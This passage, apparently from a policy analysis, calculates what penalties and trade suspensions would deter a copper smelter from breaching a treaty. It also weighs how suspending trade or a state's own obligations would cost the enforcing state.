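The later steps are necessary if inspectors miss most breaches. Suppose a breach saved the smelter $2,000 a day for 60 days, or $120,000 in total. Losing a model worth $20,000 a day for 30 days would cost it $600,000, which would deter the breach only if the chance of being caught were above 20%. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $1.2 million. A smelter that ships 19,400 tonnes of copper a year at $10,000 a tonne sells about $530,000 worth a day. If each delayed sale costs it a tenth of the copper's value, 23 days of suspended trade would cost it just over $1.2 million.

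Suspending trade also hurts the country that does it, since its factories have to buy copper elsewhere. Suspending trade with one smelter would cost it little. But if 50 sites were in breach on their government's orders, the other state might have to choose between a shortage of metal and letting the breach continue. Under the law of treaties, that state could also suspend its own obligations in response to a serious breach. This might be a real threat if the treaty limited how fast each side builds robots. Suspending the approval rule would achieve very little, because it would only expose the state's own furnace operators to the danger the rule was meant to prevent.
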